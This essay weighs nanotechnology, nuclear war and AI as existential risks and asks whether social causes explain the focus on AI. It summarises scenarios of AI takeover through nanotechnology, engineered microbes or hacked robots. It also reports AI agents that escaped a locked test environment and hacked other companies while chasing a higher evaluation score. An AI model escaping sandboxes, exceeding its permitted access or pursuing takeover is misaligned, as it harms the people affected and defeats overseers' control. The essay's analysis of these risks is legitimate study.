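Twelve years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI to kill everyone. In his 2002 catalogue, he roughly ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, starting with the most likely. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom meant this order as a basis for discussion and didn't claim much confidence in it.

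He expected a destructive nanobot to be much easier to build than a defence against it, and harder to regulate than a nuclear weapon because it would need no rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories. He cited an argument that nanotechnology would make arms races less stable than nuclear weapons had. If a country could double its arsenal every day, a rival that paused for a week would face 128 times as many weapons as before. Each side would have a strong reason to keep building, and to attack while it was still ahead.

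Yudkowsky also took nanotechnology very seriously, which is partly why he hoped AI would come first. In the 2012 thread, Shulman reported that Yudkowsky often named nanotechnology as the risk he would work on if he knew AI was impossible.

### Safer factories and a dispute about chemistry

In 2004, Drexler tried to correct the image of runaway replicators that his own book had made famous. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines, and that nobody could build runaway replicators with the tools of the time. Drexler now had in mind a factory that might fit on a desk. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes one that would run on electricity, need cooling, and take in simple chemicals such as natural gas or acetylene. It could make parts for another factory, but it couldn't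 operate in the wild.

This is a good answer to the fear of accidents, but a government that wanted a replicator as a weapon could still design one to survive outdoors. Nanotechnology's supporters had worried more about deliberate misuse for years. In *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of their book *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote that accidents seemed manageable and called abuse "the far greater problem". Bostrom's ranking made the same distinction between accidents and abuse.

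Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, raised a more basic objection, that assemblers weren't physically possible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this. Smalley had said that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle individual atoms in such a small space, and so sticky that they couldn't release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which cells use to build molecules, do precise chemistry without them, and an assembler would likewise position whole, reactive molecules.

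Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes work in water, and he pointed out that biology can't make steel, copper or crystalline silicon. He argued that a machine using enzymes would share many of the limits of living things, and that one without them would need a kind of chemistry people had failed to find for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would use no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in the right position and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

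Drexler said his calculations had survived a decade of scrutiny, and The New Atlantis (2004) agreed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. But Smalley asked for a set of reactions that would build the machine, and Drexler didn't provide one. Neither could settle the argument with an experiment. Both also had reasons to care how the public saw the argument. Smalley thought scare stories threatened support for nanotechnology research, and Drexler thought the US needed to develop molecular manufacturing before its rivals did.

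### Twenty years of little progress

Freitas and Merkle set out to build what Drexler had described. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a physicist who simulates nanoscale materials, reviewed the progress of their Nanofactory Collaboration. They had planned to place atoms on diamond mechanically, then build complex structures this way, then do so on a large scale, and finally make a factory that could produce another factory. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

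The physicist found the project's papers reasonable, but as far as he could tell, all were theoretical or computational. He didn't blame the researchers, who had received much less money than they wanted. He described the field as "fairly dead", though a commenter knew of two or three private companies that were still trying.

In 1989, researchers at IBM used a microscope to move 35 xenon atoms, one at a time, to spell out the company's name. Chemists also make huge numbers of identical molecules with every atom in the right place, but they do it by mixing ingredients under the right conditions, which limits what they can build. Drexler's replicator would have to place a billion atoms in 1,000 seconds, including those in a working computer. Nobody had publicly shown anything close to that by 2026, and the collaboration still calls the nanofactory a "proposed" system on its website.

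This doesn't prove Smalley right, because hardly anyone has tried. But it makes nanotechnology much less urgent than it looked in 1986, when Drexler thought replicators and thinking machines might surpass living things within a few decades. His research later turned to AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. In 2025, RAND examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction, and nanotechnology wasn't among them.

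### Shulman's judgement and the objection to it

Shulman had reached a similar view by 2012. He had put between 50 and 300 hours into nanotechnology, depending on how broadly he counted, and felt he was learning less from each additional hour. He thought extinction would most likely come from weapons that killed the survivors of an all-out war after both sides had collapsed. Replicators might destroy the wild plants and animals the survivors lived on, or huge numbers of small robots might hunt them down over time.

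Such weapons could reach the isolated people who might survive a plague or a nuclear war. But several things have to happen before they could kill everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of arriving before superintelligence, that there is then a 10% chance of an all-out war fought with it, and that such a war has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Slow progress in nanotechnology and fast progress in AI both reduce the first probability. If superintelligence comes first, it will either help people control nanotechnology or be a bigger problem itself.

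Shulman didn't think the risk was very large, and he hadn't found any especially effective way to reduce it, even after reading decades of work from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The second point would be a reason to give nanotechnology lower priority even if he had underestimated the danger. Not everyone agreed. Participants in the 2008 conference survey had given nanotechnology a lot of weight, and Michael Vassar, who had also studied biological risks, had worked with the Center.

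One commenter thought Shulman had left out some risks. Whoever developed nanotechnology first might take over the world and become a bad singleton without killing anyone. Nanotechnology might also lead to AI or uploads in ways that people who thought only about AI would miss. The commenter said LessWrong's almost complete silence about these risks would be justified only if there were very little opportunity to reduce them.

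Shulman replied that this was a much lower standard than the one he had applied, which was whether Muehlhauser should slow down his series on AI to cover nanotechnology too. He was happy for anyone else to take up the subject. The commenter accepted that Shulman had better things to do, but still called the situation "a collective failure of attention". I think this is fair, because Shulman gave the forum his conclusion and only a few sentences of his reasoning, so other members who dismissed nanotechnology were mostly relying on his judgement.

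### Nanotechnology in stories about AI takeover

Nanotechnology is still important in some accounts of how an AI might take over. In Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario, an AI orders proteins by courier and uses them to start building nanotechnology. He has since described the resulting machines as "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase that *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* traces to a tweet he wrote in September 2021. They would be about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and made of materials much stronger than those in living cells. Yudkowsky thinks they could kill everyone on Earth in the same second, and he presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

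Nanotechnology would also solve a practical problem for the AI. Making the chips it runs on takes power stations, mines, factories and many people, so if it killed those people too soon, it would eventually stop working. Machines that could build anything from common materials would let it replace the whole economy in days or weeks, and it would then have no reason to keep us alive.

One LessWrong commenter objected that this shortcut is "exactly the assertion people are asking for evidence of", and that the story of a fast takeoff depends on it. Yudkowsky's first step now looks more plausible than it did in 2006, because AI programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have become very good at predicting protein shapes. Smalley and Drexler argued about the later steps, in which proteins would have to build a machine that could do chemistry proteins can't do, and that machine would then build a better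 one. The physicist pointed out that accurate simulations of this kind of chemistry can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. A commenter replied that an AI could wait for months if nobody noticed it. Another thought that inventing nanotechnology might take much more computing power, which the AI might need nanotechnology to get.

Commenters also argued about what follows if this step fails. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps warning that the boilers will explode and sink the ship. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger might still be right, but the commenter thought listeners should become a little less worried. Another commenter replied that the real warning was about a clever saboteur on board, and the boilers were only an example of what he might do.

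Ruling out nanotechnology makes AI takeover less likely, but an AI could still use other methods. Suppose an AI could take over if at least one of three methods worked, and that nanotechnology has a 50% chance of working, engineered microbes 40% and hacked robots 30%, all independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 79%. Without nanotechnology, it falls to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%, which is a real drop but still more likely than not.

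Someone who doubts that nanotechnology is possible can still expect AI to take over, but has much less reason to expect it to happen within days. An AI might use microbes to kill people quickly, but microbes wouldn't make chips or repair power stations, and people would need years to build enough robots to do that work. Until then, the AI would depend on people to do it.

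## War, and whether civilisation would recover from it

Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, whereas Drexler's assemblers, mirror bacteria and superintelligence don't exist. People who rank war as the greatest risk therefore don't have to show that the danger is physically possible, or guess when someone will invent it. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, about 3% of everyone alive, and ended with the only nuclear attacks in history. Governments have since come close to launching more. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer talked him out of it.

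War also makes other disasters more likely. Troop movements in the First World War helped spread the 1918 flu, and governments have often developed biological weapons because they feared an enemy was doing the same. Countries at war with each other are unlikely to agree on limits for AI or mirror life. Preventing a war between great powers could therefore be worth much more than the war's direct death toll suggests.

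In his reply under *against "AI risk"*, Shulman argued that it would be hard to destroy all life with a war unless it involved AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology. Nuclear explosions alone would leave most people alive. Whether he was right depends mainly on how the climate would change afterwards and what the survivors could rebuild.

### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter begins with fires. A nuclear explosion ignites buildings over a wide area, and the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from every side and burns almost everything flammable. The firestorm at Hiroshima released roughly ten times as much energy as the bomb.

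The hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes out soot that stays low, but not soot that reaches the stratosphere, which starts 10 to 20 kilometres up, above the weather. There the soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, while winds spread it around the world. It can stay up for years, blocking sunlight. The land cools within weeks, less rain falls, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of this research, puts the coldest point two to three years after the war.

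Scientists have observed part of this process in smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20. The smoke rose into the stratosphere, warmed in the sunlight, climbed higher and circled the globe for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest nuclear war that researchers usually model would send up 5 million tonnes.

In 2022, Lili Xia and co-authors combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after each war in the table. The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked.

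| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

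In the worst case, the world's crops provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war, and roughly fifteen people starve for every one the bombs kill. Australia and New Zealand do much better than most countries, and Australian wheat might grow about as well as before. But both countries would probably receive many refugees.

The last column depends on how people behave as well as on the weather. It is calculated for a world in which countries stop trading food, farmers give half of their animals' edible feed to people, and whoever gets food gets just enough to survive. Under these assumptions, a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. If people instead ate all of that feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would in principle be enough for everyone after the same war. Equal sharing is very unlikely after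 a nuclear war, but the difference shows how much of the famine would come from broken trade.

### The dispute over soot

Most climate scientists who have modelled it agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. In 2018, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the smallest war in the table, from the fireballs onwards, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The work came from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, they got about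 the same cooling as earlier studies.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and one of Xia's co-authors, and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated too little fuel, too much wind, and too short a period. The team had also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers tried a range of fuel loads, defended the wind speed and the length of the simulation, and accepted that condensation needed more research. They agreed that their simulation hadn't produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so many buildings there are concrete.

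Robock's side seems to have been right about condensation. To reach the stratosphere in the tropics, a dry plume would need to be at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air at a kilometre above the ground. The plumes of simulated firestorms are less than 30°C hotter, yet they reach the stratosphere when the simulation includes moisture. This still requires a firestorm, so the argument comes back to how much there is to burn.

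Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tested this in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). If the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon washed out and the global climate didn't change. If they burned 160 kilograms, and a hundred fires like the great urban firestorms of the past started at once, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

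Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have divided over nuclear winter by employer since the 1980s. University and civilian government scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories have an interest in the answer, because weapons designed for a first strike are much less useful if a successful strike would also starve the country that launched it. Ross openly criticises the laboratories, though he accepts that the uncertainties are real. The Livermore result doesn't fit his division very well, because it supports the fear of nuclear winter if there is enough fuel.

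At Congress's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the whole subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee didn't run any models or estimate how many people would die in a given war. It was fairly confident about how the climate works, but much less so about what would burn, how high the smoke would rise, how ecosystems would react and what people would do. These uncertainties compound. For example, if each of five steps could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the final answer could be 32 times too high or too low.

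The committee also thought that many older studies had assumed wars far larger than today's arsenals allow. It suggested 2,000 warheads for a large war, assuming each country would hold back half of its weapons. It also wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. Xia's worst case uses 4,400 weapons. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than in any of the India–Pakistan wars. Fewer attacks on cities would lower that figure.

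Newer work hasn't settled the matter. The preprint *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* considers 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot and finds that the land surface can warm instead of cooling as people expect. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes simulations in which even a small regional war disrupts the climate worldwide for years. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) still warn of long-lasting effects on the climate. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, in the UN's first study of the subject since 1988.

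### Could nuclear winter kill everyone?

Shulman said in 2012 that a global nuclear war didn't seem that likely, and that the nuclear winter experts he had spoken to thought extinction was very unlikely even if one happened. These experts took nuclear winter seriously.

One of them was Luke Oman, who had worked with Robock on an influential 2007 study of the 150-million-tonne case. He put the chance that no one would survive such a case at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. His closest comparison was the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which our ancestors survived without modern technology. He expected people in places like New Zealand to live mainly by fishing and less productive farming. Two colleagues he consulted also thought the probability was very low.

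Oman had never made an estimate like this before, and he admitted that the models were uncertain. He thought there was perhaps a 1% to 5% chance that the Southern Hemisphere would suffer materially worse effects than he assumed. If those effects carried a 1% chance of extinction, they alone would add between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000 to the overall risk, at least as much as his highest estimate. Later research also suggested that Toba cooled the climate less than he thought, which makes our ancestors' survival less reassuring. But even if the risk were ten times his highest estimate, 99.9% of such wars would leave survivors.

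In Xia's worst case for nuclear war, roughly a billion people are still alive after two years, about as many as there were in 1800. Someone who thinks nuclear war is a large existential risk therefore has to explain why civilisation would never recover with a billion survivors, or even a few million.

### Metals in the ruins and coal in the ground

Shulman expected survivors to recover lost technology "with high probability". A commenter asked why, since people had needed a lot of non-renewable resources to industrialise the first time. Plenty of coal and oil is left, but it is deeper and harder to extract, and the commenter wasn't sure that a world reduced to the technology of 1600 could ever reach it.

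Shulman thought most other resources would be easier to find than before, because ruined cities contain metal that has already been mined and refined. The commenter agreed about aluminium, which takes a lot of electricity and skill to extract from ore, whereas anyone with a furnace can melt down scrap. For energy, Shulman suggested wood and other biomass, hydropower, and using less. He also thought that our ancestors had been slow to use what they had. For example, farmers are still improving crops and animals after thousands of years of breeding, so a society without much coal could keep growing richer for a long time. After many kinds of disaster, the survivors would also inherit knowledge that took centuries to discover.

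The commenter agreed about metals but thought Shulman was too optimistic about power. Dams only work in certain places, and sending electricity long distances wastes some of it and requires a large grid, which is difficult to run without a lot of technical knowledge. American grids stayed small and separate until fairly late. Biomass holds less energy than coal or oil for its weight, so it is a poor fuel for trains and aircraft. Efficient devices, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, can be hard to make in a workshop. They also reduce demand for electricity, and electric companies need many customers to keep prices low. Most electric companies failed in the first forty years of electrification. Few people know much about technology outside their own jobs, so the knowledge might not survive as well as Shulman hoped.

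These are good reasons to expect a slow and uneven recovery, but weaker reasons to expect none, because a society can go without aircraft and national grids for centuries and still make progress. Early American trains ran on wood, and factories could move to the rivers, as many did before steam engines became common. The commenter did weaken Shulman's claim that most expert opinion favoured recovery. When the commenter asked for sources, it wasn't clear that many experts had studied the question.

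More people have studied this question since. In *Out of the ashes* (2015), the science writer Lewis Dartnell asked whether a civilisation could industrialise again without fossil fuels and concluded that it would be hard but perhaps possible. He noted that Brazil makes iron with charcoal and that hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas from burning wood during the Second World War. William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that enough coal remains near the surface to power a second industrial revolution. He still wanted people to leave it in the ground, partly as insurance, which suggests that the commenter's worry could become more serious as people mine more coal.

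In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez looked at whether survivors would live long enough to try to rebuild civilisation. She considered disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the population, and thought extinction unlikely in all three cases, though she was less sure about the last. When very few people survive, the food and fuel in shops and warehouses last them much longer, which gives them time to learn to farm.

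There has never been a worldwide collapse, so none of this is direct evidence about one. Cities such as Hiroshima, and whole countries, have recovered from terrible losses, but they had outside help. The best historical evidence may be that people developed farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it wasn't a lucky accident. But industry began only once, in Britain, and then spread.

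### What recovery does to the ranking

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%, which implies that about one such war in fifty would do permanent damage. Oman's highest estimate for extinction was one in 10,000. If both are right, almost all of the existential risk from nuclear war comes from the chance that survivors never recover, or that they rebuild a much worse society.

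If recovery were certain, the risk would be 5% × 1 in 10,000, or 5 in a million over the century, and nuclear war would rank near the bottom of existential risks. If survivors had a 10% chance of never recovering, the risk would be about 0.5%, a thousand times higher. Whether survivors could rebuild industry, for example by running a foundry on charcoal, therefore matters more to this ranking than making the soot models more precise.

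Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can ignore most of this. A 5% chance of Xia's worst case amounts to about 270 million expected deaths from famine, the same as a roughly 3.3% chance of AI killing all 8 billion of us. One commenter in the 2012 thread thought Bostrom's definition of existential risk was far too narrow for this reason. To them, a future in which 99% of people die and the rest hunt and gather for a few thousand years before recovering didn't seem much brighter than one in which nobody recovers.

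### War as a risk factor

So far the argument has treated war as a disaster in its own right, but Ord thinks its indirect effects are more important. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines a risk factor as something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself. Its contribution is:

contribution of war = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk if great powers were certain not to fight

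Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if we knew that the great powers would stay at peace. He put the total risk at about one in six, so war would contribute about 1.7 percentage points. That is seventeen times the 0.1% he gives nuclear war on its own, and would make war a bigger concern than most of the individual dangers, though still well below his estimate for AI.

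The 1.7 points can't simply be added to the others, because an AI disaster that began with a careless wartime decision would count under both war and AI.

Ord's estimate of a tenth is a guess, and whether it justifies working on war is a separate question. In the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, its author argued that it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the best ways to prevent nuclear deaths were also the best ways to deal with a nuclear war's indirect effects, such as a possible change in the values people later build into powerful AI. The author thought that people worried about that effect should usually work on it directly.

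This objection is convincing for narrow measures such as storing food, which saves lives after a war but does little to make AI safer. It is less convincing for preventing war, because no one knows how to get rival governments to agree on AI while their armies are fighting.

### How an AI race could start a war

An AI race could start a war if one state attacked to stop its rival from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such an attack could instead promote stability.

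Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that rushes towards superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it might dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone might die if it loses control of the AI. The rivals will therefore try to stop it, starting with spying and secret cyberattacks on its training runs, and moving on if necessary to attacks on power plants or data centres. Since every state knows this, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that something like this situation already existed. They wanted governments to make it safer by agreeing on which actions would provoke which response, and by building data centres away from cities.

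Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power, because of AI that a rival might soon have. A rival that believed the threat might also hide or protect its data centres instead of slowing down.

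A missile launch is hard to miss, but Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government might overlook an AI breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack without cause. Peter Wildeford also doubted, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), that sabotage would be reliable enough. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy what its researchers know, and they may have copied the model elsewhere. Hendrycks has replied that imperfect deterrence could still be the best option available.

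Whether MAIM works depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If AI takes years to go from human-level to superhuman, governments have time to notice, issue warnings and start with minor sabotage. If it takes days, they would have to attack beforehand, based on a guess. The people who most fear a fast takeoff therefore have the most reason to doubt deterrence and to worry that it will end in war.

### How a war could remove caution

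War can also push countries to rush the development of dangerous technology. The United States began building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get there first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. The rest continued, even after Germany surrendered. A country that was losing a war might likewise release an AI that it would have spent another two years testing in peacetime, and its enemy might do the same out of fear.

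Wartime secrecy would make this worse, because outside researchers couldn't check the work. Still, physicists on the atomic bomb project were cautious enough to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded that it couldn't.

War could also delay AI. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there would probably cut off supplies for years, and a nuclear war could stop chip production for generations. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted, but war would be a terrible way to halt it. The survivors might build AI eventually, with less trust between countries and perhaps less concern for human life than before.

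### Arms control in late 2026

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. China was never part of New START. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* estimated that China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year.

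Both former treaty partners can add warheads to missiles they already have. This might not make a full-scale war much deadlier, since Oman expected damage to rise more slowly than the number of weapons once most large cities had burned. But it could make a war more likely if each side knows less about what the other has, so the loss of inspections matters even if neither country builds anything new.

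Governments have made some progress on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

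A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit what either side may build or let either check how close the other is to superintelligence, which is the information MAIM would need most.

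## Whether the focus has social rather than rational causes

When Dai asked his question in 2012, few people outside one web forum and a handful of small institutes worried about superintelligence. Some of those who answered him attributed the worry more to the group itself than to anything about AI. By September 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI.

### Explanations from the forum's own members

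The simplest explanations were that the founder cared about AI and that readers who agreed with him stayed. Another commenter under *against "AI risk"* thought people focus on AI because they fear an evil mind more than a mindless swarm of viruses or nanobots, the same bias that makes them more interested in evil dictators and fictional dark lords than in ordinary villains. The commenter thought no technology had shown any sign of such a mind, called unfriendly AI "pure science fiction", and wanted it far down the list of concerns.

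Someone later asked LessWrong Dai's question again in *Why focus on AI?*, this time about pandemics and climate change. One commenter drew on *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book Hanson co-wrote about hidden motives, and suggested three causes unrelated to how dangerous AI is. First, people know so little about advanced AI that anyone can offer an opinion without feeling ignorant, whereas a conversation about pandemics soon requires some biology. Second, people argue most for claims that others doubt, and hardly anyone doubts that pandemics happen. Third, a group that keeps discussing a subject finds more to say about it, which leads to more discussion. The commenter didn't worry about AI and doubted that human-level AI would arrive within a century.

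Other, more practical replies said that many members already knew computing, so working on AI was a smaller step for them than learning biology, and that plenty of people elsewhere were working on pandemics. In 2012, one commenter had said that the institute existed to reduce AI risk, and that any other risk needing long-term work should have its own group. These are sensible reasons for a programmer to work on AI, but they aren't evidence that AI is more dangerous than a pandemic.

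According to one reply, respondents to several LessWrong surveys had rated engineered pandemics a likelier existential risk than AI, and donors in the community would probably have funded work on pandemics if anyone had found good projects. If so, the forum's members agreed about AI much less than the number of posts about it suggests.

### When a cause counts against a belief

True beliefs have causes too. An astronomer believes that a comet is approaching because she saw it through a telescope, and she wouldn't believe it if the comet weren't there. The cause of a belief should lower our trust in it only if it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers call an argument that tries to show this a debunking argument. The general rule is:

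odds after hearing the belief = odds before × (chance they would believe it if true ÷ chance they would believe it if false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learn that a group of researchers is worried. If they are three times as likely to worry when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. If they would have worried whether or not the danger was real, their worry isn't evidence either way, so your estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall.

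The fear of evil minds doesn't fail this test as clearly as the commenter thought. A participant in *Why focus on AI?* imagined a hiker who sees a large shape coming down a mountain meadow. The hiker can step out of a boulder's path, but a bear can change course. Fearing things that pursue us is sensible when they exist, so the question is whether AI systems can behave that way. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were far from the evil minds people fear, but they did get round obstacles that people had put in their way.

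It is still unclear how much human-like language exaggerates the danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such language may make speculative AI minds seem vivid, but calls for more research. Good stories might have a similar effect. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence easy to talk about, though that doesn't make it the greatest risk.

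A more serious problem is that discussing a risk improves the arguments for it, which affects even readers who ignore the history and judge the arguments for themselves. Many people have spent years improving the case for AI risk, while the forum relied mostly on Shulman's brief verdict on nanotechnology. A danger that nobody has studied for long will usually have weaker arguments behind it, even if the danger is just as great.

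### The founder's change of mind

Yudkowsky was 20 when he helped set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible. He has written that he used to expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and then do it. Within a few years he decided this was a mistake, and the institute turned to making AI safe.

This history supports the founder explanation only in part. Yudkowsky thought AI was the most important thing in the world before he thought it was dangerous, so he would probably have kept writing about it whatever the risks turned out to be. His readers therefore learned little about the risks from his choice of subject. His belief that AI would be dangerous by default is harder to attribute to social causes, because it meant abandoning the plan he had founded an institute to pursue. But someone who already expects AI to decide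 humanity's future may find it easy to move from expecting paradise to expecting doom.

LessWrong's founder did not invent the worry about AI, either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that "the dominance of the machine" was coming closer as machines became more capable. If the founder had had other interests, LessWrong might not have discussed the subject, but other people would still have raised it.

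### Recruitment, money and ideology

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this small group became a field. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. The student chooses a career to reduce AI risk, joins a company that builds language models, and then notices that the same community is influencing industry, universities and governments.

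Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A new recruit might read forecasts by members, enter a competition that members judge, and later publish research for other members to cite. Funding helped too, including large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community survived, so it can't have depended on his money alone.

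People inside the field have noticed similar problems. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the university clubs and retreats that multiplied in 2022 and 2023, and says recruiters had an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments were solid. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths. One strength is that academics often have to convince reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

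None of this makes the field's conclusions false. Cancer researchers also recruit students, award prizes and cite each other. But they can test whether a treatment works, while nobody can yet run an experiment on superintelligence, so a mistaken assumption about it could go uncorrected for a long time.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in 2024. They asked why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their answer was "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, introduced on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the ideals behind AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres argue that these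 ideals lead to systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility. They would prefer researchers to build testable systems for well-defined tasks.

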